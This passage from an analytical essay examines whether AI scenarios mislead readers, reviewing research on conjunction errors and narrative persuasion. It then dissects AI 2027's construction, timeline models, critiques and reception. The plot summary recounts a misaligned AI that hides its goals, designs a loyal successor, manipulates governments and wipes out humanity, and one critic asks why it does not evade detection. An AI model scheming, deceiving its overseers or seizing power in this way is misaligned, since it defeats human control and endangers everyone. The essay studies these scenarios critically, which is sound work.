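
Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who collected political experts' forecasts for some two decades, found that an open mind can make this effect worse, even among experts. *Expert Political Judgment* (2005) divides the experts into hedgehogs, who explain most things with one big idea, and foxes, who draw on many ideas and distrust grand theories.

Foxes were the better forecasters, and they learned more from their mistakes. Tetlock calculated how much each expert should have revised their beliefs after a surprise, given the odds they had stated beforehand. Jason Collins reports in *Tetlock’s Expert Political Judgment* that foxes made about 59 per cent of that revision and hedgehogs about 19 per cent.

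The book's seventh chapter describes how Tetlock had experts work through scenarios to see whether this would make them less attached to their favourite future. One exercise was about Canada, at a time when Quebec might have seceded. The experts split broad possibilities into more detailed ones and judged how likely each was. Probabilities for a complete set of mutually exclusive futures must add up to one, but theirs added up to more, and the foxes' totals were the highest.

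For example, suppose an expert starts with a 70 per cent chance that Canada stays together and a 30 per cent chance that it breaks up. She then considers four ways it might break up, finds each somewhat plausible, and gives each 15 per cent. Break-up now has 60 per cent, but she leaves staying together at 70 because she has no new reason to doubt it, so her probabilities add up to 130 per cent. This expert is a fox, and her willingness to take all four stories seriously normally makes her a better forecaster than a hedgehog, who would probably have dismissed three of them as silly.

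Someone who reads only one AI scenario may overestimate its likelihood, and an official who reads six may overestimate the likelihood of all of them. If the scenarios don't overlap, the official can catch this by writing down a probability for each one and for "none of these", then checking whether the total exceeds 100%.

Forecasters can learn this habit. In *Better forecasting*, Collins describes a tournament in which some participants received less than an hour of training a year in developing scenarios. The training covered best and worst cases, drivers and assumptions, and the rule that the probabilities of all the options must add up to 100 per cent. Others were trained in probabilistic reasoning. Collins says there is little evidence that teaching people about their biases improves their decisions, and treats this training as a rare exception. Axios' *A new science of prediction* (2020)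 reported on a proposal to combine scenarios and forecasting for governments and businesses. Scenarios would set out several possible futures, and forecasters would put probabilities on possible events.

### Getting lost in a story

The forecasters in Istanbul read a single sentence, but someone who reads a long scenario may become absorbed in it. Green and Brock (2000), in *The Role of Transportation in the Persuasiveness of Public Narratives*, called this absorption "transportation". They measured it with fifteen questions, such as whether readers pictured the events, felt moved or let their minds wander.

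In the first experiment, 97 students read a true account of a psychiatric patient who stabs a little girl to death in a shopping mall. The half who were more absorbed thought such violence more common, scoring 11.35 against the other half's 10.26 on a measure combining two eight-option questions. They also tended to favour tighter restrictions on psychiatric patients, though that difference fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. The account didn't argue for either view.

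In the second experiment, 69 students read the same account and then went back to circle "false notes", places that contradicted a fact or made no sense. The more absorbed readers circled about four on average, while the others circled between ten and eleven. This fits Green and Brock's theory that absorbed readers are less able or less willing to question what they read, but it also fits the opposite explanation, that readers who notice mistakes find it hard to stay absorbed. The best evidence for Green and Brock's theory comes from a later experiment with 258 students, in which instructions that reduced absorption also reduced agreement with the story.

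Labelling a story as fiction or news made little difference to how it affected readers. Green and Brock told some students in bold type that the account was fiction and others that it was a newspaper report. Both groups were equally absorbed, and their beliefs mostly didn't differ. In the first experiment, about a third of the students afterwards misremembered the label or couldn't recall it. A note at the top of an AI scenario saying that it isn't a prediction may have similarly little effect.

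Few officials could judge whether a passage about training runs or chip supplies was plausible, however critically they read it, whereas any student could judge a scene in a shopping mall.

### Stories against plain arguments

Later researchers have pooled many experiments on stories and found moderate effects. Rahmani, Montano and colleagues (2025), in *The persuasive effects of narrative entertainment*, combined 77 experimental comparisons of films, television series and radio dramas, with 24,380 participants in 12 countries. The beliefs of people who saw or heard a story were about 0.3 standard deviations closer to its message than those of people who got no message or an unrelated one. A shift of that size would take someone from the middle of the group to about the 62nd percentile. The effects were about as large after a delay, but they tended to be smaller in real-world settings than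 in laboratory or online experiments.

Fourteen of the comparisons tested a story against a message that presented the same content in another form. The stories did slightly better on average, but the difference was not statistically significant for any outcome, and fourteen comparisons are too few to rule out a modest advantage. Rahmani and colleagues suggest that stories may influence people mainly by attracting those who would never sit through a lecture. If that holds for AI, a scenario changes officials' minds mainly because they read it to the end, and a briefing with the same premises would leave them with the same assumptions if they finished it too.

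Lawmakers may also react differently from the students and online volunteers who take part in most of these studies. In *Evidence of Heterogeneity in the Direction and Magnitude of Narrative Effects*, Xu, Winett and Niederdeppe (2021) tested the same two messages about childcare policy on three groups of Americans: 1,747 members of the public, 297 state legislators and 500 users of Prolific, a website that recruits people for surveys. One message told the story of Alisha and Jason, working parents in Denver who struggle to find good, affordable care. The other made the case without characters or a plot.

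The story won over some members of the public who had opposed the policies, but it backfired among the legislators. They mentally argued against the story more than against the plain message (3.45 against 2.93 on a seven-point scale). They were also less willing to promote the policies, apparently because of Republicans who had opposed them from the start. Only the Prolific users found the story more absorbing than the plain message, as the theory predicts people will.

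This result comes from one story about a partisan issue that was live in most states at the time, and legislators are a special kind of policymaker. A civil servant who reads about an AI crisis may have no settled position to defend. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that whatever moves students will move people in power. Politicians spend much of their working lives listening to advocates tell moving stories, and have probably learned to resist some of them.

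### What a story adds

Stories can still be useful to people outside a field. *Memory and Comprehension of Narrative Versus Expository Texts*, a 2021 meta-analysis by Raymond Mar and colleagues, found that people understood stories more easily than essays and remembered them better. This is a serious advantage for a minister with an hour to spare, because she can't question an assumption that she has forgotten or never understood. But she will also remember a false premise better if she reads it in a story.

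Imagining a neglected outcome can also make people less overconfident. In *Reasons for Confidence* (1980), Asher Koriat, Sarah Lichtenstein and Baruch Fischhoff had people answer general-knowledge questions and say how sure they were. Those who wrote down reasons why their answer might be wrong judged their own accuracy better, while writing down reasons in its favour didn't help. A scenario can have a similar effect on an official who assumes that next year will resemble this one, because it gives him a detailed reason to think otherwise. Tversky and Kahneman accepted using scenarios to stimulate the imagination and show that an outcome was feasible, but objected to using them as the main way to estimate probabilities.

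A rise in someone's estimate after reading a scenario is not in itself evidence of a mistake. If he had never considered the event, his first estimate had little basis. Koriat and colleagues could tell that their participants had improved because general-knowledge questions have known answers. But nobody can yet say whether an official who raises his estimate of the chance of losing control of AI from 2 to 10 per cent has got closer to the truth.

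### Experiments with AI stories

Researchers have begun to test how reading about AI risk changes people's views, but few have used stories. Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang, two political scientists, surveyed 2,440 American adults in March 2024, as ScienceBlog reported. Some read that experts expected human-level AI by 2026, others by 2030 or 2060, and a control group read no date. The dates had little effect on when people expected automation to affect jobs, or on what they wanted the government to do about it. In UC Merced's *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI*, Menon and Zhang call Americans' beliefs about automation "stubborn". Their texts were short and had no plot, so the experiment is weaker evidence about the effect of a long scenario built around the same date.

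The closest test of how a vivid AI scenario affects judgements of risk is *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025), which surveyed 111 people with training or experience in machine learning. Field randomly gave each participant one of four readings. One was an excerpt from *Situational Awareness*, Leopold Aschenbrenner's essay series about very fast AI progress, which Field chose as an emotionally powerful near-future scenario. The baseline was a *Wired* article that mentioned neither AGI nor extinction. Participants rated nine statements about AI risk before and after reading, and Field found no significant difference between the readings' effects on these ratings. One participant dismissed a reading as "just the usual dramatic narrativization of events".

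Field takes this as a sign that experts hold settled worldviews. That may be right, but only 87 people continued past the reading, or about 22 for each text. With groups that small, he would probably have missed an effect as large as the one Rahmani and colleagues report.

Ordinary readers changed their views more, though only on some questions. Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, gave 97 Americans excerpts from three articles about catastrophic AI risks. Afterwards the readers thought worse of AI's effect on society and had less confidence in safety testing. The evidence for the first change was overwhelming. The evidence for the second was weaker, and the questions about testing differed before and after the reading, which may explain part of that change. The results were inconclusive for views on whether humans might lose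 control of AI, the subject nearest to the plot of AI 2027, and the evidence favoured no change in views on whether AI would replace human workers. The excerpts contained arguments and warnings rather than a connected story, and Hou and colleagues did not test how long the changes lasted.

*The As-If Machine* (2026) describes experiments with more personal stories, on the policy topics of science funding and protecting satellites from cyberattack rather than AI itself. An AI system supplied the structure and physical detail of a scenario, and participants added their own perspective and feelings. Compared with a standard written vignette, the personal scenario made distant risks feel closer by nearly the same amount for both topics. Its effect on attitudes varied more, shifting views by 0.54 standard deviations on protecting satellites but by only 0.16 on science funding, which had received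 about 30 times as much news coverage. A scenario may therefore have most influence on issues where people haven't yet made up their minds. Specific details also gave participants a definite claim to reject. Conjunction experiments rarely detect this drawback, since their participants read a sentence and have little reason to argue with it.

Only one of these experiments combined a fictional AI crisis with estimates of probability. The LessWrong post *conflict scenarios may increase cooperation estimates* reports an experiment on 42 people recruited from a Telegram channel connected with that forum. About half first imagined being the American president and learning that China had made an AI breakthrough. All 42 then estimated the chances of four kinds of cooperation between the two countries. Imagining the crisis may have raised the estimates, which is the opposite of what people fear when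 they call such stories self-fulfilling. But with about 21 people in each group, the difference could easily be due to chance.

None of these AI experiments tested policymakers, and no published experiment appears to have measured officials' or legislators' beliefs before and after they read an AI scenario. The nearest evidence is the childcare story that backfired. A proper test would give one group of officials a scenario and another the same claims in a plain briefing, then ask both groups how likely they thought the premise and the ending were. If the scenario made officials prepare for a fast takeoff without making them think it more likely, the planners' defence would hold. If the scenario raised their estimate of the premise more than the briefing did, the story form itself would have led them to accept the premise without scrutiny.

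## AI 2027: how the scenario was built and what it assumes

The most important assumption in AI 2027 is that AI systems will soon do AI research many times faster than people can. The story presents this as a series of events, in which one system makes research 50 per cent faster and the next triples the pace. The reasons for believing it and the writers' doubts about it are mostly in boxes, footnotes and separate forecasts outside the story.

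### The plot

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2027* opens in mid-2025 with AI agents that can order a burrito but often bungle their tasks. A fictional American company, OpenBrain, builds the world's largest data centres and focuses on AI that can help with AI research. By early 2026, its Agent-1 has made the company's algorithmic progress (better methods, not more chips) 50 per cent faster. China, short of advanced chips, gathers its researchers and computing power around a company called DeepCent.

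In January 2027 Agent-2 triples the pace. OpenBrain keeps it in-house, but in February Chinese spies steal its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Agent-3 follows in March. It codes better than any human and reasons in strings of numbers that researchers can't read. By September OpenBrain has Agent-4, which is better at AI research than any human, and 300,000 copies make a year's worth of algorithmic progress every week. Agent-4 is misaligned, meaning its goals are not the ones its makers intended, and it plans to design a successor loyal to itself. The safety team finds suggestive evidence of misalignment but no proof, and in October someone leaks the team's memo to the *New York Times*. With DeepCent two months behind, a committee of executives and officials has to decide whether to keep using Agent-4.

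In the ending the AI Futures Project wrote first, the committee votes 6–4 to continue. Agent-4 builds Agent-5, which becomes a trusted adviser to most senior American officials. The American and Chinese AIs talk both governments into an arms race, then propose a peace in which one jointly designed AI replaces them both. The new AI serves the goals of the two that designed it, and in mid-2030 it kills almost everyone with biological weapons.

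In the other ending, the committee votes 6–4 to slow down. Researchers cut the link between the copies of Agent-4, question them separately, catch them contradicting one another and shut the system down. OpenBrain goes back to models that reason in readable English, and by April 2028 it has a superintelligence that does what it is told. The president has meanwhile made rival American companies sell OpenBrain most of their computing power. China's misaligned AI secretly betrays its own government. People survive and grow rich, but a committee of ten to twenty controls the AI, and the story leaves open whether the committee ever gives up that power.

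### How the team wrote it

Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) explain in *AI 2027* that they wrote the scenario one period at a time until they reached an ending, then scrapped the draft and did it again. They drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and on comments from more than 100 people. They added the slowdown ending later because they also wanted to show a more hopeful outcome from roughly the same starting point. They describe their goal as "predictive accuracy" and recommend neither ending as a plan.

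Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author, published an earlier scenario, *What 2026 Looks Like*, in August 2021. It was less elaborate, and he got many things wrong, but he foresaw export controls on AI chips and training runs costing $100 million. His co-author Scott Alexander, a blogger, writes in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* that OpenAI hired Kokotajlo a year later, which limited what he could say in public. Kokotajlo left in 2024 and founded the AI Futures Project to write the sequel.

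Eli Lifland, a forecaster and another co-author, described the division of labour in AXRP's *50* (2026), an episode of a podcast about AI safety research. He wrote the first draft in early 2024, with some help from Kokotajlo. Thomas Larsen joined in mid-2024, and Romeo Dean worked part-time on computing power and security. Alexander rewrote several drafts, including the last, to make them more engaging. His rewriting added no evidence, but Lifland thinks it contributed a great deal to the scenario's success.

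The team chose the year early. When they began writing, 2027 was roughly Kokotajlo's median for AGI. His median had moved later by the time they published, but moving the story to 2028 or 2029, or halving the speed of the takeoff, would have required a lot of rewriting, so they made few such changes. The forecasts of when AI will automate coding and how fast it will improve after that came late in the project. Lifland says they mainly explained the reasoning behind the story, though the takeoff forecast did affect the spacing of some milestones. The forecasts of computing power and of the AIs' goals influenced the text more directly. The dates that appear next to simulation output mostly did not come from the simulations, though readers will naturally assume they did.

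The team spent some time trying to write a good ending in which the world gets much longer than two or three months to solve alignment. They couldn't find one whose geopolitics seemed realistic to them, so the published slowdown ending depends on luck. They learned this by writing a scenario, which is the sort of benefit that defenders of scenarios promise. How much the failure proves depends on how good the team's judgement of international politics is. That is not their speciality, although dozens of AI governance experts commented on the work.

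### What a reader of the story alone misses

The AI 2027 website presents the story beside a panel that shows figures such as OpenBrain's revenue and computing power. Expandable boxes contain technical explanations and caveats, and footnotes qualify individual sentences. The site also includes the simulation code and five supplements, which cover computing power, timelines, takeoff, AI goals and security.

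Someone who reads only the story misses how uncertain the forecasts are. In one box the team explain that their forecasts up to the end of 2026 mostly extend existing trends, and that everything after that is much harder to predict. During 2027 the AIs in the story go from doing most of a research engineer's job to surpassing all humans at everything. The team call this pace roughly their median guess, but they think it could plausibly be up to about five times faster or slower, so the story's year could take anywhere from about ten weeks to five years. An official working out how long he would have to act needs that range more than almost anything else on the site, but he has to open a box to find it.

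Whether a prediction came true can also depend on a footnote. In the scenario, by late 2025 chatbots in public use no longer cause incidents as extreme as those of 2023 and 2024, such as when Google's Gemini told a user to die. In July 2025 Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, began calling itself "MechaHitler". Going by the main text alone, this would make the prediction wrong, but a footnote limits it to behaviour that users had not encouraged, and users had partly prompted Grok. In the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026), Lifland leaves it unclear whether the case counts against the prediction.

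### The premises that carry the plot

Besides research speeding up, the plot depends on four premises: one American company has a clear lead, China follows closely, the strongest systems stay inside the company, and those systems become misaligned.

In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain's rivals are three to nine months behind. Soon after publication, Max Harms, who writes about AI risk, objected that several companies would probably be racing side by side. The AI Futures Project replied in its blog post on reactions and criticism that most industries have a technological leader, and that in a very fast takeoff even a short lead becomes a large gap in ability. By early 2026, the team estimated that the real gap between the top American companies was no more than two months. The project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) is a later scenario in which OpenBrain has two American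 rivals a month behind it. A closer race makes the October vote harder, because a company that pauses could fall behind an American competitor as well as China.

In the story, China has about 12 per cent of the world's AI computing power, and stealing Agent-2 helps it stay close. Harms and the host of the YouTube channel AI Explained both thought the team underrated China's chances of keeping up by itself. If they are right, the theft is a vivid detail but isn't necessary to the ending, which only requires a rival close enough to make a pause look dangerous.

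Anton Leicht, who writes about AI policy, challenged the scenario's secrecy. He argued that investors and governments are betting on predictions about AI, and will want to see successful products before they invest much more. The team answered that the takeoff would last only about a year, and that private demonstrations could sustain investment for that long. They pointed out that a start-up called Safe Superintelligence was worth $30 billion without having made a product. Their reply depends on the scenario's central premise of a fast takeoff. If the takeoff lasted five years, which the team also consider plausible, private demonstrations would hardly be enough.

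### Two premises, layer by layer

AI 2027 presents the speed-up in AI research as fact. Agent-3 becomes a superhuman coder in March 2027, and by August OpenBrain's AI can do every part of AI research better than people. A box in the text defines the "progress multiplier" that measures this speed-up. A multiplier of 1.5 means that a company makes as much algorithmic progress in one week with AI as it would in a week and a half without it.

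The AI Futures Project's *Takeoff Forecast* puts the chance that the first superhuman coder would already be a superhuman researcher at 15 per cent. Otherwise, it gives an estimate of four years for human engineers working without AI to get from one to the other, with an 80 per cent chance that the true figure is between one and a half and ten years. If AI made progress five times as fast throughout, those four years of work would take nearly ten months, with a range from under four months to two years. In the story, the multiplier keeps climbing and the step takes five months.

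Readers have to go to the interview to learn where such numbers came from. Lifland told AXRP that the team based the multipliers on rough calculations and on surveys, which asked, for example, how much better a company's top researcher is than its median one. The estimates of years of human work were "a bit more rough". Kokotajlo had ideas about some of them, and Lifland extrapolated the rest. The story gives a month and the supplement gives a range, but the interview shows that the range rests largely on two people's judgement.

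AI 2027 puts its doubts about misalignment in boxes and a supplement. The main text describes Agent-4 as misaligned "like all its predecessors", but the box on the subject describes one of those predecessors, Agent-2, as "mostly aligned". There the team also note that the literature has no consensus on what goals such systems would have. In another box they concede that the first AIs to automate research might still reason in honest, readable English, which would make misalignment much easier to notice and the story "importantly different and more optimistic". One of the supplements sets out rival hypotheses about AI goals. Lifland recalls giving the particular kind of goals in the story perhaps a 10 or 20 per cent chance, but he is less doubtful about misalignment in general, which the team thought the likelier outcome.

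A patient non-expert can therefore find both premises, and some of the doubt about them, without reading any code. It is much harder to see how the story would change under different premises. The project later built an interactive model that lets anyone change the inputs and see new dates, but it doesn't update the story. An official who wants to know what the White House would do in a five-year takeoff has to write that scenario themselves.

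### Why 2027 when the team expected it later

The team saw 2027 as roughly the most likely year, but their median estimates were later. At publication, Kokotajlo's median for AGI was 2028 and Lifland's was about 2031. FutureSearch (2025), a forecasting company that co-wrote the timelines forecast, expected superhuman coders to take about three times as long to arrive as the project's own forecasters did.

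The team explained the gap in response to an alternative scenario by the writer Yitzi, in which a stock market crash, a conflict over Taiwan and public protests delay the takeoff into the 2030s. If each event has a 30 per cent chance of happening, a writer who always picks the likelier outcome will leave out all three. But if the events are independent, the chance of avoiding all of them is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 34 per cent, so the chance of at least one is about 66 per cent. Most such shocks cause delay, so the median date is later than the date in a story without them.

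Lifland sees the same problem with surprises of every kind. If something extraordinary has a 3 per cent chance of happening each month, the best guess for any month is that it won't. Over two years, though, the chance of at least one such event is about 52 per cent. He thinks the team should perhaps have put more strange events into the story, but each one would have given critics another improbable event to criticise.

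In November 2025, more than seven months after publication, the team added a note about modes and medians to the front page "to prevent misunderstandings".

### The curve that reaches infinity

The most detailed technical criticism concerns the date of the superhuman coder. The AI Futures Project's *Timelines Forecast* defines a superhuman coder as an AI that works much faster than a research engineer, and that a company could run in thirty times as many copies as it has research engineers, using 5 per cent of its computing power. One of the forecast's two methods extends a trend measured by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. METR times skilled people on software tasks, then finds the length of task at which an AI succeeds half the time, or 80 per cent of the time. This "time horizon" had doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2024, and about every four months after that.

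The forecasters had to guess whether the doublings would keep getting faster. They gave about equal weight to a curve with a constant doubling time and to one where each doubling takes 10 per cent less time than the one before. titotal (2025), in *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models*, worked out what the second curve implies. (titotal is the pen name of a computational physicist.) The first doubling takes 4.5 months, the next 4.05, the next about 3.65, and so on. Infinitely many such doublings fit into a finite time:

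4.5 + 4.05 + 3.65 + … = 4.5 ÷ 0.1 = 45 months.

The time horizon therefore becomes infinite in under four years, whatever it was at the start. The critic Peter Johnson had already tested this by changing the starting horizon from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds. The most likely date for the superhuman coder was still mid-2026, although the median moved to 2035.

The curve also turns a large disagreement among the forecasters into a small difference in dates. Lifland thought a superhuman coder would need a time horizon of ten years, while another forecaster thought six weeks would be enough. If doublings always took 4.5 months, AI would reach the six-week threshold more than two years before the ten-year one. On the accelerating curve, the gap is less than eight months, without accounting for AI speeding up the research.

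titotal found the arguments for this curve weak. The forecasters had noted, for instance, that companies were releasing models sooner after training them. titotal pointed out that this would make recent progress look faster than it really was, and Lifland agreed to drop the argument. He also told AXRP that the 10 per cent figure had simply seemed "roughly reasonable".

In reply to Johnson, the AI Futures Project admitted that they had built the curve in a "quick-and-dirty way" that doesn't work from every starting point. But they thought it unfair to apply the curve to "a sloth with an abacus", because their reasons for expecting acceleration concern AIs that can already carry out long tasks. They had also relied more on their second method, which estimates when AIs will master a set of test tasks and how long they will then need to handle real work. This problem affects that method much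 less.

Lifland's best argument for expecting the curve to bend upwards is that AI will eventually beat the best humans at tasks of every length. Its time horizon will then be infinite, which a curve with a constant doubling time never reaches. This is a good reason to expect a bend at some point, but it doesn't show when. When the interviewer, Daniel Filan, asked whether someone with other intuitions could just as legitimately put the infinite point in 2045, Lifland called the dependence on intuition unavoidable until forecasters agree on a trend to extrapolate. In December 2025 the project added a disclaimer that the forecast relied "substantially on intuitive judgment".

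The team found another error themselves. They had assumed that if AI doubles the speed of research, progress doubles too, which ignores that the easy discoveries run out. Lifland's extreme example is an AI that makes researchers a million times as productive when their algorithms are already close to perfect, so hardly any progress is left to make. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) corrected this. It puts full automation of coding about three to five years later than the old model did, in large part because it predicts less help from AI before that point.

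Objections, including some from outside the project, changed the forecasts but not the dates in the story. Lifland says he adjusted the model in response to titotal, and credits Johnson with leading him to problems in it. Both men could analyze how the model worked, but an official could not have raised the objections that changed the numbers, because they were about code and equations.

### The bottleneck argument

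Steve Newman, a software entrepreneur, disputed the takeoff itself. According to the AI Futures Project's summary, he argued that the forecast implies people working without AI would need about a hundred years to reach superintelligence, and that AI cuts this to about a year, a speed-up he put at 250 times. He cited Amdahl's law, a rule from computing that the part of a process you can't speed up limits how much faster the whole can go. For research to go 250 times faster, no more than 0.4 per cent of the work can continue at the old pace. Newman expected at least one part of the work to remain hard to speed up.

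The team endorsed a reply by Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher. He argued that once an AI is better than the best human at every research task, no task has to wait for a person. He granted that experiments would still have to wait for chips, but he guessed that a typical employee at an AI company gets a tenth as much out of a given amount of computing power as the best employee does, so an AI well beyond the best might get a hundred times more out of it than that employee.

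The dispute is therefore about how far better judgement can make up for a shortage of chips. Lifland and his colleagues call this judgement "research taste", the ability to choose the right experiments and interpret them well. In their newer model, unlimited coding ability without better taste makes research only about fifteen times faster. Better taste can do more because it helps the AI improve its own software, which improves its taste again. Suppose that making the software ten times as efficient improves the AI's taste enough to multiply research effort by 10^M, and that the next tenfold gain needs 10^β times as much accumulated research. Progress keeps accelerating if M is greater than β, because research effort then grows by more than the next gain requires, but the acceleration fades if M is smaller. The most important number in the takeoff, how quickly AIs acquire research taste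 as they become more capable, is one of the least tested. Lifland told AXRP that nobody had publicly studied it.

### The record so far

In February 2026 the AI Futures Project graded the scenario's predictions for 2025 and found that measurable progress had been about 65 per cent as fast as predicted. By August 2026 the figure was about 75 per cent. Most of the scenario's descriptions of 2025 were on track, though Lifland admits that some of them were easy to predict.

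The results behind the average varied widely. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly more than the $18 billion predicted. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software faults, the scenario predicted a score of 85 per cent by mid-2025, and the best actual score was 74.5 per cent. METR's time horizon grew at 1.04 times the pace of a typical run of the original model that matched the scenario's dates, but at only 0.66 times the pace of the curve on the website, which the team had drawn wrongly. AI's contribution to research was well behind the prediction, mainly because the team now think they overestimated it at the start of 2025. They made that estimate before a METR trial found that experienced programmers worked more slowly with AI tools than without them. The AI Futures Project has suggested that the revised estimate makes the grade "arguably" too harsh.

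The forecasters graded their own predictions, and the overall score depends on how the grades are averaged. Counting each prediction equally gives a mean of 75 per cent and a median of 84. Lifland preferred to average by category because seven of the fifteen predictions were about computing power, and that method gave a lower score.

If progress continued at 65 per cent of the story's pace, the takeoff would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. After allowing for slower growth in computing power and staff, the team moved this to between mid-2028 and mid-2030. In the AXRP interview, recorded some months before its release in August 2026, Lifland said Kokotajlo's median for AGI was 2030, two years later than at publication, with about a 20 per cent chance of AGI by the end of 2027. Lifland's own median had moved from about 2031 to 2035, and his median for superintelligence was 2036, though he thought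 recent progress might bring his dates forward a little. The year each considered most likely had moved much less, to 2028 or 2029.

None of this is a strong test of the central premise, because in the scenario AI speeds up research only modestly before 2027. Two reports from autumn 2026 test it more directly, but they disagree. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, probably mostly because AI was helping with the research. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026) reported that Google DeepMind had found no significant speed-up in its own progress, although AI wrote most of its production code. The following month, however, Koray Kavukcuoglu, a senior leader at the company, said AI's help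 in building its successors was a major factor in the company's recent gains, according to The News International.

At the end of 2026 in the story, AI makes algorithmic progress 1.9 times as fast. Algorithms account for about half of all progress, so overall progress is only about 1.45 times as fast. By that measure Anthropic is at least level with OpenBrain, even though METR compared Anthropic with a period when researchers already had some help from AI, and the story compares OpenBrain with a company that has none. But METR's estimate covers well-specified tasks, and the tenfold and fiftyfold speed-ups in the story's 2027 also require AI to get much better at choosing which experiments to run. If one laboratory is accelerating while another isn't, the leader may also extend its lead, which would bring back the single dominant company that the team had begun to drop from their scenarios.

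## AI 2027: how forecasters, officials and the public read it

The AI 2027 website had almost a million visitors in its first few weeks, according to the AI Futures Project. Its authors gave talks at Harvard and OpenAI, and explained the scenario to the conservative talk-show host Glenn Beck and to Lawfare, a publication about national security law. The following month the US vice president mentioned that he had read it, but only forecasters clearly did any work with it.

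### Bets, tariffs and a gap in the plot

The team asked sceptics to bet against them, and soon confirmed two bets. Diego Basch bet $100 at even odds that no AI would reach AI 2027's superhuman coder milestone by the end of 2028. Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, bet that AI 2027 would prove less accurate than *What 2026 Looks Like*, the scenario Kokotajlo had published in 2021. Kulveit pays $800 if AI 2027 has been at least as accurate by April 2028, and otherwise collects $100.

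At those odds the team breaks even if AI 2027 has a one in nine chance of matching its predecessor. The team member who wrote up the bets joked that they were "basically giving money away to Jan", which implies a lower chance. There is no agreed way to score a whole story, so the two sides named possible judges, including Philip Tetlock and whichever three AI systems are best at the time.

The team noticed that most of the bets people offered depended on whether an intelligence explosion, a rapid and self-reinforcing burst of AI progress, would happen in 2027 or 2028. They asked instead for conditional bets on what would happen if it did. These are a better test of a scenario because a bet on the date doesn't test the other events in it. An intelligence explosion could happen on time without the theft or race the scenario describes, or happen in 2035 and follow the scenario closely.

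Other readers questioned individual assumptions. The technology writer Azeem Azhar calculated that President Trump's tariffs could add 15 to 17 per cent to the cost of an advanced data centre. The team accepted the figure but replied that the computing power behind the largest models was growing about fourfold a year. At that rate, a company that could buy 17 per cent less data centre capacity would make up the loss in less than two months. The team allowed for a delay of a few months and conceded that a full recession might matter more.

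The host of the YouTube channel AI Explained expected AI to beat people on every public benchmark by 2027 or 2028. But he thought even a system like the story's Agent-2 would have odd weaknesses, because specialist companies would keep data that nobody else had. Lifland pointed him to the part of the timelines forecast that estimates the gap between benchmarks and real work. The host had already read it, and replied that it left out two of his four concerns and assumed a third would not be a problem. They still disagreed, but both knew that their disagreement was about this part of the forecast.

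A few readers questioned whether the plot was plausible. Wei Dai, a computer scientist who has long written about AI risk, asked why Agent-4 doesn't fight back when OpenBrain's staff catch it, since it knows their detection methods and could anticipate the danger. Kokotajlo said he had considered this and left the story unchanged, because Agent-4 might be brilliant at research but poor at company politics, or the committee might act before it noticed. He suggested that readers who found this unconvincing could treat it as an objection to the slowdown ending. That is a large concession, because human intervention works in that ending, which makes it the one officials would most want to learn from.

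The team's case was weaker on politics. Max Harms doubted that the Trump administration would be as sane and predictable about AI as it is in the story. The team replied by citing one recent decision, to stop China from buying Nvidia's H20 chip, as a sign that the administration could take good advice. A White House official could have told them more about this than any forecaster, but the critics they answered in their round-up were mostly writers, technologists and podcast hosts.

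### The vice president in Rome

The best-documented official reader of AI 2027 is JD Vance. *New York Times* columnist Ross Douthat interviewed him on his podcast (*JD Vance on His Faith and Trump's Most Controversial Policies*, 2025). Kokotajlo had been the previous guest. When Douthat raised AI, he called Vance the administration's "point person" on the subject.

Vance expected AI to change work fairly slowly. He said there are more bank tellers now than when people predicted that cash machines would put them out of work. He thought truck drivers would end up with safer and better-paid jobs. He worried more about teenagers growing attached to chatbots, and about a world, perhaps very soon, in which no bank account is secure and AI disrupts communications from space.

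Vance then said he had read "the paper of the guy that you had on", though he hadn't listened to the episode. He didn't name it, but he almost certainly meant AI 2027. Douthat asked whether the US government would be able to pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control. Vance said he didn't know, and that if America paused and the People's Republic of China (PRC) did not, Americans might find themselves "enslaved to PRC-mediated AI". He also said the American government was not equipped to provide full moral leadership on AI, and that he hoped the Pope would.

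AI 2027 had evidently not persuaded Vance of its central premise, a very fast takeoff. He reassured truck drivers by talking about bank tellers, which someone who expected such a takeoff would not do. This should give some comfort to people who worry that officials absorb a story's assumptions without noticing. But Vance didn't mention the premise at all, so he may have set it aside without weighing it.

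### Was it a warning about China or an argument for slowing down?

Readers who follow AI safety closely disagreed about what the interview showed. One critic said people had read AI 2027 as a warning about losing to China. The critic argued that protecting humanity and beating China look like the same task in the scenario, because the race takes up much of the text and only the American AI turns out safe. In the critic's view, if the authors wanted the White House to take a pause seriously, they had failed.

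A defender replied that Washington had treated every emerging technology as a contest with China for more than a decade, so a vice president not dismissing a pause was a remarkable result for one piece of writing. The critic still disagreed, arguing that officials who have to choose between pausing and beating China will always choose beating China.

Vance's words are weak evidence for either side. Douthat was the first to bring up both the pause and "the arms race component", which he attributed to reasons Vance had already given. Up to that point, Vance's remarks on AI had covered cybersecurity and space but not China. Because Douthat put both ideas in one question, Vance would be likely to mention both in his answer, whatever he had been reading.

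The danger Vance described also differs from the one in the story. He feared an AI that serves Beijing, but in AI 2027 the Chinese AI turns on Beijing in both endings. Vance would have had to misread the plot to get his fear of China from it. More likely, he already had that fear when he read the scenario.

The defender is right that Vance didn't reject a pause. Vance's objection was practical, and somebody could in principle answer it by finding a way to check whether China had paused too. But Douthat had asked whether the government was capable of pausing, so we can't tell from Vance's answer, "I don't know," whether he thought a pause would be wise. There is also no answer to the same question from before he read the paper to compare it with.

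### A nightmare scenario in Congress

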